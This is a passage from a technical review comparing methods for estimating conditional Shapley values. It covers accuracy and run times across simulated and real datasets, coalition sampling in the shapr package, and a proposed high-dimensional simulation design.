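Even the least accurate way of modelling the dependence removed more than half of the error. The best combination uses the empirical method only for coalitions of up to three features. These are just 175 of the 1,022 coalitions, but they cover three of the nine intermediate coalition sizes, and each size carries the same total weight. The combination's advantage may be somewhat overstated, because Aas and colleagues chose the three-feature limit after seeing the methods' results in their experiments.

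### Eight features and four levels of dependence

Olsen and colleagues compared many more methods on their eight Gaussian features with correlation $\rho^{|i-j|}$, using 1,000 training observations and $K=250$ draws per coalition. The table lists the leading methods for models of increasing difficulty. "Parametric" covers the Gaussian, copula and generalized hyperbolic methods, and "generative" covers conditional inference trees and the autoencoder VAEAC. Regressions in the table are separate regressions unless labeled otherwise.

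| Explained model | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.3$ and $0.5$ | $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | inference trees and linear surrogate, then independence | linear regression, then parametric and other smooth regressions | same |
| Linear with products of two features | inference trees, then independence and parametric | parametric, then projection pursuit and generative | parametric, then projection pursuit |
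| Three cosines, five linear terms | inference trees and independence | parametric, then additive regression | same |
| Eight cosines | parametric | parametric, then generative | parametric, then additive and projection pursuit |
| Eight cosines with interactions | parametric | parametric, then generative | parametric, then projection pursuit |

The independence method is at or near the top for several models at $\rho=0$ and is often the worst at $\rho=0.9$. Its error can become very large, as in the linear model with coefficients 0.2, −0.8, 1.0, 0.5, −0.8, 0.6, −0.7 and −0.6. As $\rho$ approaches 1, each feature nearly determines the others, so the conditional Shapley values become equal. Their average size is 0.06 because the coefficients nearly cancel. The marginal values, which the independence method estimates, have an average size of 0.52 and differ from the conditional values by 0.52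 on average. A perfect marginal estimator would therefore have almost nine times the error of an estimator that returned zero for every feature.

The same calculation shows that comparing MAEs across values of $\rho$ can mislead. An MAE of 0.05 is about a tenth of the average true value at $\rho=0$, but nearly as large as that average when $\rho$ is close to 1. This does not affect rankings at a fixed $\rho$.

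The parametric methods are the most accurate on most models because all three can represent Gaussian features exactly or almost exactly. On the linear model, however, separate linear regression is the most accurate method for every $\rho$ above zero. The Gaussian method differs from it there only in using 250 random draws, so the Gaussian method's extra error is integration error, which a larger $K$ should remove.

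The linear surrogate does well only at $\rho=0$, because its single coefficient per feature cannot fit every coalition once the features are correlated. The surrogate methods then fall to the bottom of the ranking, alongside the independence method.

*Supplement to A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Model-Agnostic Shapley Value*, by Olsen, Glad and colleagues, adds seven more models between these steps. Separate linear regression still performs best when the first feature enters through a cosine and the other seven linearly. But the cosine term has a coefficient of 0.2 and accounts for only about 0.2 per cent of the variance of the generating function at $\rho=0$, so the model is practically linear.

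With eight cosines, linear regression fails completely. A cosine is symmetric around zero, so it has no linear relationship with any of the features. The regression therefore predicts roughly the average for every coalition, and the Shapley formula gives all eight features the same value.

### Why separate regression improves

Separate regression improves relative to the other methods as $\rho$ rises. Olsen and colleagues attribute this to the regression problems becoming easier. For example, if $f=x_1$ and only feature 2 is known, the variance around the regression line is $1-\rho^2$, which falls from 1 at $\rho=0$ to 0.19 at $\rho=0.9$. With 1,000 training observations, the typical error of a fitted line falls from 0.045 to 0.019 over the same range.

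However, lower residual variance also helps the Monte Carlo methods. In the same example, the standard error from 250 draws falls from 0.063 to 0.028. The regressions must have another advantage, which may be that a simple regression can approximate an interaction when dependence is strong. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal, their product is nearly $(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$, a sum of one-feature curves. For two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, the best additive function explains a fraction $4\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)^2$ of the variance of $x_1x_2$.

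| Correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of $x_1x_2$ that an additive regression misses | 100% | 70% | 36% | 1% |

This is consistent with the result for the linear models with products, where separate additive regression improved particularly at high $\rho$. By contrast, strong dependence is hard to model with inference trees.

Part of this advantage depends on the study's choice to let only neighbouring features interact. At the highest setting, neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.9, but features 1 and 8 have a correlation of only 0.48, and an additive regression would miss 39 per cent of the variance of their product. The simpler regressions would probably have gained less if distant features had interacted.

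In the hardest models, additive regression is less accurate than projection pursuit regression, which can represent interactions. At $\rho=0$, the two interactions in the first of these models account for 94 per cent of the variance of the generating function, so a method that misses even part of them has a large error. Adding two more interactions left the ranking of the methods almost unchanged.

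### Skewed features, more data and other models

Olsen and colleagues repeated all the experiments with skewed Burr features. The average correlation between features ranged from 0.25 (dependence parameter $\kappa = 3$) to 0.80 ($\kappa = 0.5$). The method that fits a Burr distribution was the most accurate. The generalized hyperbolic method also did well even though it assumes the wrong distribution, while the Gaussian and copula methods were less competitive than before. VAEAC was generally the best method outside the parametric group, but additive and projection pursuit regressions often beat it when the model had no interactions.

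These runs do not isolate the effect of dependence, because lowering $\kappa$ also makes the tails heavier. At $\kappa=0.5$, two of the eight features have infinite variance, so a few extreme observations can dominate an average error. Olsen and colleagues found larger errors for such observations.

The Burr experiments also show that a complicated surrogate is not always worth its training time. Linear surrogates with interaction terms and polynomial surrogates were often more accurate than both neural networks. Training VAEAC for longer did not systematically improve it either, and the authors suspect that its versions differed because of their random starting weights. A comparison that trains each network only once could therefore rank two similar networks by chance.

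With 5,000 or 20,000 training observations, additive and projection pursuit regressions improved further in the simpler experiments, but the Gaussian and copula methods were still more accurate in most cases.

Parametric methods remained the most accurate, followed by generative ones, when the explained model was a projection pursuit model or a random forest instead of the additive model. Among the separate regressions, projection pursuit did well when the explained model had the same form, while boosted trees were better for the random forest. This supports matching the regression to the explained model, although the differences in MAE were tiny.

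### Run times with eight features

Olsen and colleagues timed the methods on the additive model with two interactions at $\rho=0.5$. The times are processor times for 250 explanations.

| Method | Training | Explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5 seconds | 36 minutes |
| Empirical | 4 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Gaussian | under 0.1 seconds | 37 minutes |
| Conditional inference trees | 3 seconds | 14 minutes |
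| VAEAC | 56 seconds | 38 minutes |
| Separate linear regression | 0.3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Separate additive regression | 35 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Separate projection pursuit | 99 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Separate boosted trees | 6 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| Separate random forests | 59 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Surrogate network, Olsen and colleagues' design | 7.5 hours | 2 seconds |
| Surrogate network, Frye and colleagues' design | 13.9 hours | 2 seconds |

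The slowest method was not among the most accurate. In this experiment a surrogate random forest, which took 66 minutes in total, matched or beat both neural networks.

Calls to the explained model took about 35 of the Gaussian method's 37 minutes. With a linear model, which is much faster to call, the method would take about a minute and a half, slightly less than the projection pursuit regressions take. The empirical method and the inference trees are faster here because they call the model less often.

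Tuning accounts for much of the regression time. In a second set of timings in the supplement, Olsen and colleagues give projection pursuit regression one term per known feature instead of choosing the number by cross-validation. This cut its time from 115 seconds to 5, with little loss of accuracy. Using default settings reduced the time for random forests from 56 minutes to 40 seconds. Frye and colleagues' network took 44 minutes instead of almost 14 hours when training ended after the validation error stopped improving.

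VAEAC can also learn to generate the prediction along with the unknown features, which avoids calling the model. That cut its time from 40 minutes to 5, but this version was consistently less accurate than the ordinary one on the Burr data.

### The rerun with TabPFN

In 2026, Olsen and Christensen reran the experiment with eight cosines and two interactions, adding the pretrained network TabPFN. Parametric methods were still the most accurate at every $\rho$. Generative methods were second at $\rho=0$. TabPFN was close to them at $\rho=0.3$ and more accurate than they were at 0.5 and 0.9, both as a separate regression and in its best surrogate version. It was also the most accurate method in each of the two regression groups, ahead of projection pursuit regression, which had previously been the strongest alternative to the parametric methods at $\rho=0.9$.

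TabPFN normally averages eight estimators, each of which runs the network on a slightly altered copy of the input. Using one estimator instead of eight reduced the prediction time from 134 to 18 seconds and the total from 210 to 64 seconds, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. These are elapsed times on a graphics processor, so they are not directly comparable with the 100 seconds of processor time for projection pursuit regression. They do show that a large network can now handle all 254 coalitions in about a minute. The three versions of TabPFN were about equally accurate as separate regressions, although the oldest had a few more large errors at high $\rho$.

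TabPFN performed relatively poorly when the explained model was a random forest, which is consistent with the advice to match the regression to the model. Olsen and Christensen report no error figures for this run, so it is unclear how much accuracy TabPFN lost. Because they tested only one forest, it is also unclear whether the steps in its predictions or some other property of the model caused the problem.

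### Objections to the design

Gaussian features may favour Gaussian methods. Olsen and Christensen report that the parametric methods became notably less accurate when they repeated the experiment with Burr features. In the earlier Burr runs, however, one method fits a Burr distribution, so it again assumed the correct distribution. The ranking without that method is more informative for someone who does not know the distribution, and VAEAC was generally the most accurate in it. The clustered features of Aas and colleagues provide a similar test, because none of the methods fitted a mixture of clusters. The empirical method was the most accurate in that test.

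The simulations therefore support only the claim that parametric methods are hard to beat when the distribution they assume is correct or nearly correct. Olsen and colleagues limit their recommendation in the same way. They also note that on their real data sets, the parametric methods were less accurate than the best alternatives, except on the data that looked most Gaussian.

Unequal tuning favoured the regression methods, which Olsen and colleagues found usually needed tuning to be competitive. This is a smaller problem for the main result, because the parametric methods were the most accurate without tuning, so tuning cannot explain their lead. Projection pursuit regressions with a fixed number of terms were nearly as accurate as the tuned version, which suggests that tuning also does not explain why separate regression overtakes the generative methods at high $\rho$. It still could,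 because a tuned VAEAC might have stayed more accurate than separate regression.

Several of the methods were also developed by the researchers comparing them. Aas and colleagues proposed most of the dependence-aware methods in their study. The larger comparison included the inference-tree method and VAEAC, which its researchers had helped to develop, and a new surrogate network, which they introduced to show that they could improve on the one by Frye and colleagues. They also had to adapt Frye and colleagues' network, because its original marker for a hidden feature, −1, works only for positive data. They used −5 instead. They trained the network for 3,000 passes, whereas Frye and colleagues had used between 2,000 and 10,000, but the shorter training probably did little harm because the validation error reached its minimum long before the last pass.

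The results do not seem biased toward the authors' own method. With Gaussian features, the most accurate methods at moderate and high dependence were mostly a standard Gaussian model and projection pursuit regression, which dates from 1981. The authors' surrogate network was usually more accurate than its rival but rarely ranked near the top overall, and a different group developed TabPFN.

The evidence is also limited because all three studies have authors at the Norwegian Computing Center, and the 2026 rerun uses the generating function, sample sizes and correlation structure of the earlier study. The new results are therefore comparable with the old ones, but they share any peculiarity of the design, such as interactions only between neighbouring features. The larger study also describes only one training set of 1,000 observations for each setting. Its broad ranking of methods recurs across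 many models, but a small difference between two methods in one setting could change with another training set.

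## Accuracy and cost as the number of features grows

The simulations of dependence used at most ten features, so the researchers could evaluate every coalition. With more features, they would have to leave some coalitions out and estimate more relationships between features from the same data.

### What grows

| | $d=8$ | $d=14$ | $d=20$ | $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions, without the empty and full ones | 254 | 16,382 | 1,048,574 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ |
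| Evaluations per ordering | 9 | 15 | 21 | 101 |
| Rows in a full surrogate table, 1,000 training observations | 254,000 | 16 million | 1 billion | $1.3\times10^{33}$ |
| Parameters in the covariance matrix | 36 | 105 | 210 | 5,050 |

Separate regressions and conditional inference trees need one fit for every coalition they use, so the number of fits grows as in the first row unless they sample coalitions. The number of evaluations for permutation sampling grows much more slowly. Reducing a feature's standard error to a tenth of the standard deviation of its contributions takes 100 orderings at any $d$, which is 900 evaluations with 8 features and 10,100 with 100. Regression estimators also seem to stay accurate with a budget proportional to $d$. At $m=10d$, the relative squared error of Leverage SHAP was 0.004 with 12 features and 0.014 with 101.

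The covariance parameters affect accuracy more than cost. For a linear model with Gaussian features, where the Gaussian method amounts to linear regression, the expected squared error of $\hat v(S)$ with $N$ training observations and unlimited draws is

$$\frac{|S|+1}{N-|S|-2}$$

times the variance of the prediction that remains when $S$ is known. With 1,000 observations and half of the features known, this is 0.5 per cent at $d=8$ and 5.4 per cent at $d=100$. Getting back to 0.5 per cent at $d=100$ takes about 10,000 observations. No increase in $m$ or $K$ helps, because this is distribution error.

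### Why local averaging fails

When many features are known, the empirical method has no training rows that resemble the explained observation. The method measures distance in standard deviations per known feature. With 1,000 training rows and Gaussian features, a typical row is 1.4 away from a randomly chosen observation. The nearest row is about 0.4 away when seven features are known and about 1.0 away when 50 are known.

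In the second case, the nearest row is hardly more similar to the patient than the other rows are, so no bandwidth works well. A small bandwidth keeps little more than the nearest row, and increasing it soon includes almost all the rows. Strong correlation between features does not help, because the Mahalanobis distance rescales correlated features so that every direction counts equally.

Large coalitions are easier for a parametric method because it has few unknown features left to model. Jullum and colleagues therefore let users of the *shapr* package choose a different method for each coalition size, for example a flexible one for small coalitions and a Gaussian distribution for large ones.

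### Real data with 7 to 14 features

Olsen and colleagues also compared their methods on four real data sets: shellfish measurements (Abalone), disease progression in diabetes patients, ratings of red wine, and the Adult census data. They used Abalone twice, with and without the animal's sex as a feature. Olsen and Christensen later ran TabPFN with the same training sets, test sets and models to explain. The first table gives MSE_v for a selection of methods. The last row is for TabPFN version 2 with eight estimators. Scores are comparable only within a column.

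| Method | Abalone, $d=7$ | Abalone, $d=8$ | Diabetes, $d=10$ | Wine, $d=11$ | Adult, $d=14$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 8.68 | 9.14 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Empirical | 1.54 | – | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.22 | – | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate projection pursuit | 1.17 | 1.19 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.24 | 1.26 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
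| Separate boosted trees | 1.19 | 1.21 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Surrogate network, Olsen and colleagues' design | 1.17 | 1.19 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| Separate TabPFN | 1.14 | 1.15 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.029 |

The times below are processor times, except for TabPFN, where they are elapsed times on a graphics processor.

| Method | Abalone, $d=7$ | Abalone, $d=8$ | Diabetes, $d=10$ | Wine, $d=11$ | Adult, $d=14$ |
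|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1.4 min | 3.9 min | 38 s | 4.0 h | 1.2 h |
| VAEAC | 2.6 h | 11.8 h | 22 min | 6.2 h | 5.5 days |
| Separate projection pursuit | 2.3 min | 3.6 min | 5.4 min | 25 min | 14.5 days |
| Separate random forests | 1.2 h | 2.5 h | 1.0 h | 9.4 h | 98.6 days |
| Separate boosted trees | 6.3 min | 18 min | 19 min | 1.7 h | 35.4 days |
| Surrogate network, Olsen and colleagues' design | 3.9 days | 2.0 days | 1.5 h | 24 h | 3.5 days |
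| Separate TabPFN | 1.9 min | 4.4 min | 12 min | 28 min | 3.0 days |

The best older method usually had the same form as the explained model: projection pursuit on Abalone without the sex feature, random forests on Wine and boosted trees on Adult. On Diabetes, where the explained model was a linear regression on principal components, separate linear regressions scored 0.126 and took two seconds.

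TabPFN was the most accurate method on Abalone and Diabetes. Olsen and Christensen describe it as slightly worse than the tree-based regressions on Adult and Wine. That is a fair description for Adult, where TabPFN also took three days instead of 35. With a single estimator, it took about 11 hours and scored almost the same. The description understates the gap on Wine, where TabPFN's score was twice that of random forests and about the same as that of the independence method. The variant also trained on real data did somewhat better, at 0.129.

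Several methods never finished on the Adult dataset. Olsen and colleagues judged conditional inference trees too slow. The surrogate regressions required a table of 491 million rows. Its inputs take up about 110 gigabytes, and fitting the regressions ran out of memory on a server with 768 gigabytes.

### Why these data sets do not isolate the effect of $d$

The benefit of modelling dependence seems to shrink as $d$ grows. The best method's score is an eighth of the independence method's on Abalone and almost two thirds of it on Adult. But the average absolute correlation between the continuous features also falls, from 0.89 on Abalone to 0.35 and 0.20 on the next two data sets and 0.06 on Adult. The Adult figure is misleading because it leaves out the eight categorical features. These are surely dependent, since the data record education both as a category and as a number, and marital status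 overlaps with family relationship.

The data sets also differ in the explained model and in the number of training rows, which is 3,133 for Abalone, 332 for Diabetes and 30,000 for Adult. VAEAC was trained for 10,000 passes on Wine and 200 on Adult. MSE_v also includes the unknown floor, which differs between data sets.

The running times are also hard to attribute to $d$. Boosted trees took 500 times as long on Adult as on Wine, but Adult has only eight times as many coalitions. The remaining factor of 63 comes from the time per fit, which rose from 3 seconds to 3 minutes with more training rows, many categories and a different computer. Testing the effect of $d$ on real data would require removing features from a single data set, and even then each subset would need a new model.

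### Sampling coalitions

The usual way to handle more features is to estimate $v(S)$ for only a sample of coalitions. This adds coalition-sampling error to any distribution error the method already has. On Adult, a budget of $20d$ coalitions would require fitting 280 boosted models instead of 16,382. At three minutes each, the 280 models would take about 14 hours.

*shapr* uses KernelSHAP with paired coalitions for this, and changes how it weights them. Standard KernelSHAP gives each distinct coalition a weight equal to the number of times the sampler drew it. Two coalitions of the same size should count equally, but by chance the sampler may draw one of them once and the other four times. The package replaces the count with

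$$w_S\propto\frac{p_S}{1-(1-p_S)^L},$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of drawing $S$ and $L$ is the number of draws. This is proportional to the expected count, given that the sampler drew $S$ at least once. With ten features and 100 independent draws, the expected count is 2.3 for a coalition of one feature and 1.01 for a coalition of five.

According to Jullum and colleagues, Olsen and Jullum found in extensive experiments that combining pairing with corrected weights matches the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5 to 50 per cent of the coalitions. Pairing has a large effect on its own and accounts for part of this reduction.

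The same sampled coalitions are used for every explained observation, so a separate regression needs only one set of fits. In a simulation study, however, explaining more observations does not average out the error from this shared draw of coalitions, so the study has to repeat the draw.

### Stopping when the estimates settle

With more than five features, *shapr* by default adds coalitions in rounds until the estimates are stable. After each round it resamples the coalitions to estimate a standard deviation for every Shapley value, and it stops when

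$$\operatorname{median}_i\left(\frac{\max_j \text{sd}(\hat\phi_{ij})}{\max_j\hat\phi_{ij}-\min_j\hat\phi_{ij}}\right)<t,$$

where $i$ runs over the explained observations. For the heart-disease patient, with values of 9.5, 6.5 and 2, a threshold of $t=0.02$ requires every standard deviation to be below 0.15. In the package's own example, with seven features, the run stopped after 90 of 128 coalitions, when the ratio had fallen to 0.019.

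The number of coalitions this rule needs depends on much more than $d$. Aanes (2026), in *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, ran it with separate linear regressions on three data sets. The rule used all 2,048 coalitions for the 11 features of Adult, 2,744 of 65,536 for 16 features in life-expectancy data, and 200 of about two million for 21 simulated Gaussian features. The 21-feature run took under seven seconds, and its median difference from full enumeration was below 0.0001. A likely reason is that this value function has only weak interactions. On the life-expectancy data, the median difference was 0.038 years, about two weeks.

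Because the rule uses a median, up to half of the explained observations can still be above the threshold when it stops. It also accounts only for error from coalition sampling, so estimates based on a badly wrong distribution can converge just as quickly as good ones. Each method would stop at a different $m$, so a study comparing methods at equal budgets should switch the rule off and fix the number of coalitions.

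### Grouping features

Treating a group of features as one player reduces $d$. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, explained a model of relapse-free survival that used the activity of 500 genes and six other features from 845 colorectal cancer patients. Treating the genes as one player leaves seven players and 128 coalitions.

Grouping features adds no estimation error by itself, but it changes the target, since a group's Shapley value is generally not the sum of its members' values. Estimating $v(S)$ also still requires a distribution for all 500 genes. Van de Wiel and colleagues represent the genes with ten principal components. When the genes are unknown, their program draws the ten components given the known features, then uses the gene profile of the patient whose components are closest to those drawn.

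The components explain only about half of the variation in the genes, so this step may add distribution error. Using 20 components did not change the results qualitatively. This is reassuring, but it does not test the estimates against true Shapley values. A simulation with grouped Gaussian features could do that, because their conditional distributions are known.

The study also used the fact that genes influence disease stage and not the reverse. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orderings that place causes before their effects. If all three gene-related players must come before disease stage, 72 of the 128 coalitions remain. This restriction again changes the quantity being estimated, and the change is not small. When the study divided up the model's C-index, which measures how well predictions rank patients by survival, the genes' share rose from 0.130 to 0.173 and the share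 of disease stage fell from 0.091 to 0.062.

### One model for all coalitions

VAEAC and the surrogate networks avoid fitting a model for each coalition. Olsen and colleagues suggest them for high-dimensional data, though they expect these methods to lose accuracy there too. On Adult, VAEAC almost matched the best method, but both surrogate networks had higher (worse) scores than the independence method, which needs no training. Olsen and colleagues' network scored 0.045 and Frye and colleagues' scored 0.085, compared with 0.041 for independence.

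The choice of training coalitions becomes more important as $d$ grows. Olsen and colleagues' network hides each feature with probability one half during training. At $d=8$, 3 per cent of the training examples have exactly one known feature. At $d=100$, about 95 per cent have between 40 and 60 known features, and examples with one known feature never occur in practice. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size equal total weight, so the network would have to extrapolate for the rare sizes. Drawing the coalition size uniformly from 1 to $d-1$, and then choosing that many features at random to be known, would avoid this problem.

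### A shortcut for linear regressions

Aanes speeds up separate linear regression without leaving out any coalitions. Ordinary software goes through all the training rows again for each coalition, although the regressions share most of their arithmetic. Aanes's program computes $X^\top X$ and $X^\top f$ once, where $X$ is the table of features with a column of ones and $f$ holds the model's predictions. These are enough to solve every regression. For each coalition, the program deletes the rows and columns of the unknown features, then solves all the resulting small systems together as one large system whose matrix is mostly zeros.

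| Data | $d$ | Exact shortcut | *shapr*, all coalitions | *shapr*, stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11 | 3.7 seconds | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Life expectancy | 16 | 1.1 minutes | 131 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Simulated | 21 | 2.2 minutes | not run | 6.5 seconds |

The simulated case requires 2,097,152 regressions. Each additional feature doubles the number of regressions, and a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory could not go much beyond 21 features. With more features than that, Aanes suggests applying the shortcut to thousands of sampled coalitions.

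The shortcut agreed with *shapr*'s full enumeration to within about 0.000002 in the median, but this only shows that both programs compute the same regressions. Both still have the error that comes from estimating $v(S)$ with a linear regression. That error is smallest for linear models, which are the only models explained in the three case studies. For a model such as the sum of eight cosines, the shortcut would be faster than full enumeration, but its answer would still be wrong.

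### Using a causal graph

A known causal graph can make many coalitions redundant when the target is the do-Shapley value. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) defines $v(S)$ as the expected outcome when an intervention sets the features in $S$ to their observed values. Suppose 20 features form a chain in which each one affects only the next and the last affects the outcome. Setting a feature blocks the influence of every earlier one, so $v(S)$ depends only on the latest feature in $S$, and the 1,048,576 coalitions have only 21 distinct values.

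In general, the number of distinct values, $r$, lies between about $d$ and $2^d$. The algorithm searches the graph for each set of equivalent coalitions, evaluates one member and multiplies its value by the set's combined Shapley weight. The result is exact after $r$ evaluations. If the budget allows fewer than $r$, a sampling version avoids computing the same value twice.

The reduction in computation depends on the causal graph being correct. A missing arrow can merge coalitions that have different values, and more computation would not correct the resulting error. The method's target also differs from conditional Shapley values, because intervening on a feature breaks its link with its causes while observing it does not, so a study of conditional Shapley values can't use this method to compute true values quickly.

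### A proposed simulation

Olsen and colleagues suggest studying higher dimensions in future work. The design below is a proposal for such a study, not a published experiment, and its expected results are calculated.

The features are Gaussian with variance 1 and are grouped into blocks of four. Features in the same block have correlation $\rho$, and different blocks are independent. Increasing $d$ adds new blocks, so the dependence around each existing feature does not change. At $\rho=0.3$, the other three features in a block explain 17 per cent of a feature's variance at every $d$. If all $d$ features had this correlation with each other, the others would explain 23 per cent of a feature's variance at $d=8$ and 29 per cent at $d=128$.

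The model to explain is a known function that adds up the same term for each of $B$ active blocks:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{g(x_b)}{\text{sd}(g)},\qquad g(x)=x_1+x_2x_3+\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3.$$

Because of the three-way product, paired estimators are not automatically exact. The fourth feature of each block has no effect on $f$ but is correlated with the others. Dividing by $\text{sd}(g)$ keeps the signal variance from depending on $\rho$. The variance of $g$ is $2.25+\rho+4.5\rho^2+2\rho^3$, which rises from 2.25 at $\rho=0$ to 8.25 at $\rho=0.9$.

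| Setting | Proposed values |
|---|---|
| Features $d$ | 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 |
| Correlation $\rho$ | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Active blocks $B$ | two at every $d$; in a second series, all blocks |
| Variance of the predictions | 1 |
| Training observations | 1,000; in a second series, $125d$ |
| Budget $m$ | $5d$, $10d$, $20d$ |
| Explained observations | 100 |
| Training sets | 20 |

The true Shapley values can be computed exactly even at $d=128$. Because the blocks are independent and their terms add up, each block is a separate game with 16 coalitions, and the conditional expectations of products of Gaussian features have closed forms. If two blocks are active and the explained points have the same active feature values at every $d$, the true Shapley values do not change with $d$, so any change in the error must come from the estimator.

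**Separating the errors.** Enumerating the coalitions of a fitted $\hat v$ is impossible at large $d$, but it is also unnecessary. Apply the same estimator $\hat\phi$ to the same sampled coalitions three times, with the exact $v$, with the fitted $\hat v_\infty$ and with $\hat v_K$. The total error then splits into

$$\underbrace{\hat\phi(v)-\phi(v)}_{\text{coalition sampling}}+\underbrace{\hat\phi(\hat v_\infty)-\hat\phi(v)}_{\text{distribution}}+\underbrace{\hat\phi(\hat v_K)-\hat\phi(\hat v_\infty)}_{\text{integration}}.$$

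For the Gaussian method, $\hat v_\infty$ has a closed form in terms of the estimated means and covariances. Other Monte Carlo methods can use $K=10{,}000$ as a substitute. Regression methods have no third term. The squared sizes of the three terms need not add up to the squared total error, since the terms can be correlated.

The first part needs no fitted method, so 200 draws of coalitions take little computation. The other two parts use one new draw for each training set. Twenty training sets should be enough for a first comparison, and the spread across them can be used to judge whether more are needed. If the difference in error between two methods has standard deviation $s$ across training sets, a 95 per cent interval of $\pm\delta$ requires about $(1.96\,s/\delta)^2$ sets. With $\delta$ equal to 5 per cent of the average error, that is 16 sets if $s$ is 10 per cent of the average error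 and 62 if $s$ is 20 per cent. At $d=128$ and $m=20d$, 20 training sets require 51,200 separate regressions. Projection pursuit took 0.4 seconds per fit with eight features. At that speed, the regressions would take nearly six hours for each $\rho$, and larger coalitions will take longer.

**Measures and plots.** The main measure should be the relative squared error, since the MAE would fall as $d$ grows just because more features have a true value of zero. The main plot shows this error against $d$ on logarithmic scales, with one panel per $\rho$ and one line per method. A second plot shows the three parts of the error for each method, and a third shows error against total time. A fourth could show how much of the error falls on features in inactive blocks. With 1,000 observations at $d=128$, the 120 features in those blocks explain about 12 per cent of any active feature's variance in the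 training data by chance, so a method that uses a fitted Gaussian distribution will attribute part of the prediction to them.

If a budget proportional to $d$ is adequate, the coalition-sampling error should stay roughly level from $d=16$ up. The result at $d=8$ is less informative because $20d$ evaluations already cover most of the coalitions. The Gaussian method's distribution error should grow roughly in proportion to $d$ if the training set is fixed at 1,000 observations, but stay roughly level if the training set has $125d$ observations.

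Two aspects of the design could favour some methods. The first is that the features form independent blocks, which real features rarely do, so the study should include a version in which an interaction joins two blocks. The joined block has 256 coalitions, and the true values remain exact. The second is that the features are Gaussian, which suits the Gaussian method. Replacing each $x_j$ with $e^{x_j/2}$, in the features and in $g$, makes the features skewed and keeps every expectation in closed form, although the Gaussian copula is then the method with the correct assumption.
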